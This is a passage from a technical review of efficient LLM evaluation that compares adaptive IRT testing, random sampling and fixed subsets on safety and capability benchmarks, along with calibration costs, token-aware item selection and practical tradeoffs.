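Adaptive testing kept its advantage over random sampling for longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 items its error was 22% lower, and random sampling needed about 55 items to match it. The combined score first had to be corrected, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so OR-Bench-Hard partly cancels out the other refusal tests in a plain average. Reversing its sign raised the rank correlation between 25 random items and the full result from 0.65 to 0.82,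 a larger gain than Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got from any of their item-selection methods.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six benchmarks. They held out ten models at a time, calibrated on the rest, and averaged over 70 to 100 splits. They measured the Spearman correlation between the ranking from the short test and the ranking by full safety score. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of random items, using the better of accuracy and IRT scoring.

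| Benchmark | Items in full | Source models | Items asked | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 72 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 67 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 67 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 19 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 19 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

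The adaptive test's result with six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items is remarkable, although random sampling reached 0.93 with 38. Spagliardi and colleagues think the test's advantage fades as more items are used because the benchmark has few highly discriminating items. The adaptive test soon uses them up, and a larger random sample also includes some of them.

The adaptive test failed on SafetyBench, probably because 19 source models are too few to estimate 11,435 item discriminations reliably, and adaptive selection favours items whose discrimination is overestimated. The scoring can't be the cause, since IRT scoring with the same calibration reached 0.97 on random items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this overestimation by calibrating twice, on separate halves of their models. On AdvBench, another refusal test, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28%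 of it in the other. With a prior that discourages extreme values, they kept 68%. Good calibration therefore matters more for adaptive tests than for random samples.

On HarmBench, one study found a clear gain with ten items and the other found none. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about twice as many source models as Spagliardi and colleagues. They also measured errors in scores, while Spagliardi and colleagues measured the order of ten models. Either could explain the conflicting results.

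Spagliardi and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation of the items' discriminations by their mean as a quick check of whether adaptive testing will help. A high ratio means that a few items provide most of the information. The check has had mixed results. SimpleSafety had the lowest ratio (0.46) but a clear gain, and SafetyBench had one of the highest (0.93), perhaps because noisy estimates also spread out the discriminations.

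They also built a fixed subset by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the standard errors of the source models' ability estimates. At the lengths in the table, this subset's correlation was at most 0.05 lower than the adaptive test's. So on these benchmarks, most of the benefit came from choosing generally informative items, and tailoring them to each model added little.

### Models stronger than the source models

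An adaptive test can fail when the target model is stronger than every source model used to calibrate the test. Calibration assigns about the same high difficulty to all the items that no source model solved, because the responses to them are identical. As Hofmann and colleagues explain, a stronger model soon reaches these items, and the test can't separate the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones.

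Suppose no source model solved any of 40 items, and calibration gives each a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1. In truth, 20 of them have a difficulty of 3 and the other 20 have a difficulty of 6. A new model with ability 4.5 solves 82% of the easier group and 18% of the harder group. If we ignore the prior, its estimated ability depends on which items it happens to get:

| Items asked | Share solved | Estimated ability |
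|---|---|---|
| Only the easier 20 | 82% | 4.5 |
| All 40 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Only the harder 20 | 18% | 1.5 |

The procedure has no basis for choosing among the 40, so two equally strong models could get very different estimates. The reported standard error wouldn't show this, because its formula treats the difficulties as known.

Many calibrations delete such items. Li and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and Spagliardi and colleagues all drop items on which the source models' answers vary little or not at all. This keeps the calibration stable but removes questions that could measure a stronger model's ability. When Madaan and colleagues held out the 14 best of their 70 models, they found many such questions, including some that every weaker model had failed but that separated the strongest models well.

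Li and colleagues tested how well a calibration works for newer models by calibrating the ARC benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random, and the error in percent correct rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Accuracy fell much less than it did for regression on stronger models, but this test was easier because a later model isn't necessarily stronger. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the IRT model regularly with new models' answers. This requires running those models on every item, which offsets part of the computation that adaptive testing saves.

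The evidence on training runs is even narrower. The Fluid Benchmarking study covers six open models, and all but K2-65B have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. With 100 items per benchmark, adaptive testing cut K2-65B's rank distance from 5.1 to 2.1 and its total variation from 14.7 to 7.1, while IRT scoring on random items raised its total variation to 27.0. These results are encouraging for larger models, but they come from a single training run.

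## How the criteria trade off

A method can test a new model on very few questions only because other models have already answered many. Most gains on one criterion come with this kind of drawback on another. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how many models someone plans to test and how much each item costs to run.

### Items saved against models tested beforehand

Calibrating a benchmark of N items with M source models takes M × N answers. A tester who has to pay for those answers recovers the cost only through savings on later target models:

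break-even number of target models = (M × N) / items saved per target model

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items and calibration uses 100 source models, which requires 100,000 answers. The method then needs 50 items to be as accurate as 100 random ones. It uses 50 fewer items per target model than random sampling, so it must evaluate 2,000 target models to offset the calibration answers. If the alternative is running the full benchmark, it uses 950 fewer items each time and needs only 106 target models.

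| Items in the benchmark | Answers for calibration | Break-even against 100 random items | Break-even against full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 | 1,000 models | 112 models |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 models | 106 models |
| 14,000 (about the size of MMLU) | 1,400,000 | 28,000 models | 101 models |

Compared with full runs, a method breaks even when the number of target models is a little more than the number of source models, because each source model needs one full run and each target model saves nearly one. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their adaptive test on 17 models, each at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 68 full runs. The test then uses 2% of the items, and they put the break-even point at roughly 70 evaluations.

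Random sampling is much harder to beat, especially on large benchmarks, because calibration takes more computation as the benchmark grows and random sampling doesn't. A tester could calibrate only a random pool of 1,000 MMLU items, which brings the break-even point back down to 2,000 models. But a model that scores 70% on all of MMLU would typically score about 1.4 points higher or lower on the pool, and choosing items carefully within the pool can't remove that error.

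A project like Pythia, with its 2,464 model snapshots, can realistically run two thousand evaluations, but a company that wants to compare ten models and buy one cannot.

Public response data can reduce or remove the upfront testing of source models. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, took their right-or-wrong answers from two public leaderboards, one with 448 models on seven benchmarks and the other with about 80 on six. A tester who can download the whole response matrix saves items from the first target model onwards. If the answers of 80 of the 100 source models are public, the tester has to collect 20,000 answers instead of 100,000, and the break-even points fall to 400 and 22 models. Answers from source models that someone would have tested in full anyway don't count towards the total either.

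Free data can be poor, though. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models, and that HELM lacks answers from many models on many items. They therefore collected the roughly 7.1 million answers in their own dataset, WILD, from scratch. Public records also go out of date, which matters because most methods do badly on target models stronger than their source models. If a benchmark's owner adds 20 new source models a year to keep up, the method in the example has to test 400 target models a year to match random sampling.

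The calculation so far uses the number of answers rather than their cost, and answers from small open models cost less than answers from frontier models. If each source answer costs a tenth as much as a target answer, the break-even point against random sampling falls from 2,000 models to 200. But cheap models also tend to be weak, so using them as sources makes it more likely that the targets will be stronger than the sources.

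### Few source models against a well-chosen subset

The other way to reduce the compute needed for calibration is to use fewer source models. Some methods compensate with extra information, such as answer probabilities or hidden states. A method that records only whether each answer is right or wrong has less information for choosing items.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this with 15, 30 and 50 source models. With 15, GP-IRT had the lowest error in predicted scores but ranked the models poorly. With 30, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had lower errors and better rankings than the other methods for subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of the items. It was also best on both measures with 50 source models and 10% subsets.

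mRMR looks for the most informative items, and with few source models it can easily mistake luck for information. Imagine 1,000 items whose answers have nothing to do with the full score. About one of them would still show a correlation with the score above 0.73 across 15 source models. With 30 models that threshold falls to 0.54, and with 50 to 0.43. mRMR uses mutual information instead of correlation, but it has the same problem.

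The way Bowyer and colleagues estimate mutual information probably makes this worse. Their estimator compares each source model with its five nearest neighbours among the models that gave the same answer, and it returns zero if there are fewer than five. Taken literally, an item can have any relevance only if at least six source models solve it and at least six fail it:

| Source models | Items that can have any relevance |
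|---|---|
| 15 | solved by 40% to 60% of the models |
| 30 | solved by 20% to 80% |
| 50 | solved by 12% to 88% |

With 15 source models, mRMR would leave out most easy and hard items, however useful they were. GP-IRT's items represent the whole benchmark, so a poor estimate for one item matters less.

The scoring step has a similar weakness, because ridge regression has to fit a weight for every item in the subset but gets only one training example from each source model. When Bowyer and colleagues fixed the subsets at 50, 100 and 250 items, the advantage of kernel ridge regression over GP-IRT and AnchorPoints shrank as the number of source models per item fell. A larger subset therefore doesn't fully make up for having few source models, since it also adds more weights to fit.

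### Why low error and correct ranking can favour different methods

A method can predict scores badly and still rank models well if its errors follow a regular pattern. Bowyer and colleagues found that mRMR with kernel ridge regression scores the weakest models slightly too high and the strongest slightly too low. If three models truly score 30%, 50% and 70%, and a method predicts 36%, 50% and 64%, its average error is 4 points but it ranks the models correctly. GP-IRT's errors are less regular, and even small irregular errors can swap two models with similar scores. Bowyer and colleagues attribute GP-IRT's poor rankings to its high variance and to its tendency to choose different items when the source models change.

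They also ran a comparison that separates the choice of items from the scoring rule. They took two kinds of subset, each built with 30 source models and containing 10% of the items, and scored the same answers in several ways. The table gives Kendall's τ with the full ranking:

| Scoring rule | Items chosen by mRMR | Best of 10,000 random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.76 |
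| Kernel ridge regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |

A plain average on the items mRMR selects ranks the models as well as the best regression does. For predicting scores, by contrast, regression contributed more than careful item selection. The plain average would estimate the full score poorly because mRMR's items are mostly of medium difficulty. Regression is therefore still needed to estimate scores, but someone who needs only a ranking of models similar to the source models can skip it and concentrate on selecting items.

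### Number of items against their real cost

Item efficiency treats every item as equally expensive. Suppose a test needs a total information of 10, which gives a standard error of about 0.32, and that each of these three kinds of item is in ample supply:

| Kind of item | Information per item | Tokens per item | Items needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long mathematics problem | 0.50 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |
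| Short factual question | 0.20 | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Very easy question | 0.005 | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

The test made of mathematics problems is the shortest, but the test made of short questions is the cheapest, even though it has two and a half times as many items. Picking the items with the lowest price gives the most expensive test, because very easy questions provide almost no information and the test must include many of them.

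Krumdick and colleagues apply this reasoning to WILD. For each item, they average the number of tokens that the source models read and wrote. Their adaptive test then chooses the item with the highest value of

expected gain in information / expected tokens

Krumdick and colleagues measure how many tokens a test uses, counting an input token as half an output token because models need fewer resources to read text than to write it. A test that selected items by information alone needed 141,000 tokens to predict accuracy on unseen tasks with an average error of 7 percentage points. Dividing each item's information by its token count reduced this to 22,000, about 85% less. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens did much worse than dividing information by tokens.

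Accounting for token use changes which items are selected. With 64 items to choose, the version that ignores token use often picked intermediate algebra problems and items from DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic. Neither task was among the ten most frequently chosen by the version that accounts for token use. That version relied much more on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and on MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which take about 120 tokens each. Other tasks that use few tokens, such as ARC, didn't make the top ten, presumably because they were less informative.

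Adjusting for token use suits someone who wants a good average prediction over 112 tasks. A team that cares about mathematics has reason to be more careful, because the average can be good even when the error on a few tasks is large. Mathematics was already among the hardest areas to predict without the adjustment, so saving tokens could weaken the test's coverage of it.

Taking token counts into account doesn't always lead to a better choice, either. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) studies which whole benchmarks to run from a larger suite. Across the benchmarks in HELM's version of MMLU, the number of items correlated strongly with the number of tokens (Spearman correlation of 0.83). The correlation was only 0.14 in HELM Lite and 0.33 in HELM Classic, which have more varied tasks. Using token counts to choose benchmarks helped more often than it hurt, but not at every budget. On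 HELM Classic, the version of the main selection method that used token counts never beat a random choice.

The price of an item also depends on the model that answers it. In the ranking procedure by Balkır and colleagues, two models with similar scores need more testing, and an answer from either of them helps to settle their order. The procedure tests the model with the highest value of

(standard error)² / ((items answered + 1) × cost per item)

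If the estimates for two models are equally uncertain at the start and one model costs ten times as much per item, the cheaper model ends up with about three times as many items. For example, giving the cheaper model 42 items and the expensive one 13 measures the difference between them about as precisely as giving each 20. This takes 55 items instead of 40 but costs 22% less. In experiments, stopping early and favouring cheaper models together cut costs by 39% and the number of items by 32% compared with a fixed-length test.

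LaRT has an unused advantage here, because its second equation predicts how much text a particular model will generate on a particular item. That is most of what a tester needs to estimate the compute for running that item. An average over source models can't account for a target model that generates five times as much text as usual on hard problems but the usual amount on easy ones.

### One ability against several

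A single ability per model is simple to estimate, but it can't represent a model that is unusually good at one thing. Suppose two models have the same general ability, but one has had extra training in mathematics. IRT with a single ability gives both the same chance of solving an algebra problem, say 50%, while adding a second ability for mathematics could raise the specialist's predicted chance to 82%. But the tester must then estimate two abilities for each target model from the same few answers, and calibration must estimate an extra discrimination for every item.

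Two studies came to opposite conclusions about whether modeling more than one ability is worthwhile. For Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues fitted models with two to five abilities to each benchmark separately, found no consistent improvement in fit, and kept one ability per benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues fitted one model to all their tasks together and got better predictions with three abilities than with one.

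The results probably disagree mainly because the datasets differ in variety. Items within one benchmark are fairly alike, so adding a second ability to the model explains little more. WILD's items range from chemistry to reading comprehension. Even in WILD, a factor analysis attributed almost 70% of the variance to a single factor, and at most three factors were stronger than random data would produce.

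Krumdick and colleagues' own results support this explanation. In one test, they restricted the method to a single task, so that it answered some items from the task and predicted accuracy on the rest. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Items asked | One ability | Three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 128 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Hofmann and colleagues found that within one task, modeling three abilities is hardly better than modeling one. Bowyer and colleagues tried GP-IRT with one, five and ten abilities on single benchmarks, and one was usually best. Five abilities ranked the models better in two cases, both with more data: 30 source models with 15% subsets, and 50 source models with 10% subsets.

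Hofmann and colleagues wanted to know how a model was doing on a particular benchmark during training, while Krumdick and colleagues wanted to predict results on tasks the model had never seen. For such predictions, estimating several abilities instead of one reduced the overall error only when there were enough answers. With 16 items, the overall errors were similar, though estimating three abilities worked better on mathematics and estimating one worked better on SQuAD. With 128 items, estimating three abilities gave a lower error on every task. The extra abilities also helped a great deal with the model that was hardest to predict, a small Qwen2 model specialized in mathematics.

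Regularization, which discourages complicated explanations of limited data, explains the rest. Krumdick and colleagues had only 55 source models at a time, fewer than the 102 in Fluid Benchmarking, so they had less evidence about each item. With a standard three-ability model, adaptive tests often did worse than with one ability when there were few tasks and items. They changed the formula so that a general ability g always counts:

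P(correct) = logistic(a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the extra abilities, and k₁ and k₂ set how much the item depends on them. The fitting procedure then maximizes

fit with all abilities + λ × fit with g alone

The second term favors solutions in which g alone explains as much as possible, so the extra abilities mostly account for the rest. This nearly closed the gap on short tests and kept the advantage on long ones.

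A method that relies heavily on general ability could also have the problem that Hofmann and colleagues had with a single ability shared by all benchmarks, which hid Amber-6.7B's decline in truthfulness. This is especially likely if a short test happens to include no questions about truthfulness. Krumdick and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether the method would detect one ability falling while the others rise. Estimating a separate ability for a benchmark is safer when monitoring only that benchmark. Estimating several abilities makes more sense for predicting performance on many tasks, provided that the response matrix covers a wide range of them.

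### The practical costs of adaptive testing

An adaptive test can use fewer items than a fixed subset and still take much longer. Suppose an agent task takes ten minutes, and the tester can run as many tasks at once as needed:

| Procedure for 50 tasks | Rounds | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed subset | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Short shared test, then a subset tailored to the model | 2 | 20 minutes |
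| Adaptive, ten tasks at a time | 5 | 50 minutes |
| Adaptive, one task at a time | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

A graphics processor can process many short questions together in not much more time than it needs for one. For testers who run the model on their own hardware, 50 questions asked one at a time may therefore take longer than several hundred asked in a batch. Bowyer and colleagues give batching as one reason to prefer fixed subsets, along with simplicity and ease of interpretation.

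The two middle rows of the table are compromises. Ling and colleagues describe methods that first give every model the same few items, find earlier models that answered similarly, and use those models to choose the rest of the subset. Each model gets its own subset, but all the remaining items can run at once. Adaptive testing in batches loses some precision because it chooses a whole batch from the same ability estimate. This loss matters most in the first round or two, when the estimate is still changing a lot.

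Testing in batches also affects when to stop. A tester who compares two equally good models after each of five batches, using the usual 5% significance threshold every time, has about a 14% chance of wrongly declaring a difference at some point. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends group sequential testing, which spreads the permitted risk of error over all the planned checks. In the paper's version, each of five evenly spaced checks would use a threshold of about 1.6%. Testing can still stop early when one model has a clear lead, but a close comparison needs somewhat more data than it would with a single check at the end.

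Giving models different items makes their results harder to compare. When two models answer the same items, some of the sampling error cancels out, because an unusually hard sample is hard for both. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, using the same items halves the variance of the difference between their scores. An adaptive test loses most of this benefit, and an error in its calibration may bias the comparison towards one model.

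To reproduce an adaptive test result, another laboratory needs the item parameters, the selection rule and the starting point as well as the questions, and a single different answer early on can change which items come next. Ling and colleagues therefore recommend keeping complete logs of every test. The logs also help when the benchmark's owner refits the IRT model to include newer LLMs, which leaves the old ability estimates on an outdated scale. The owner can re-estimate those abilities from the logged answers without rerunning the LLMs, though the items will still be those selected under the old calibration.
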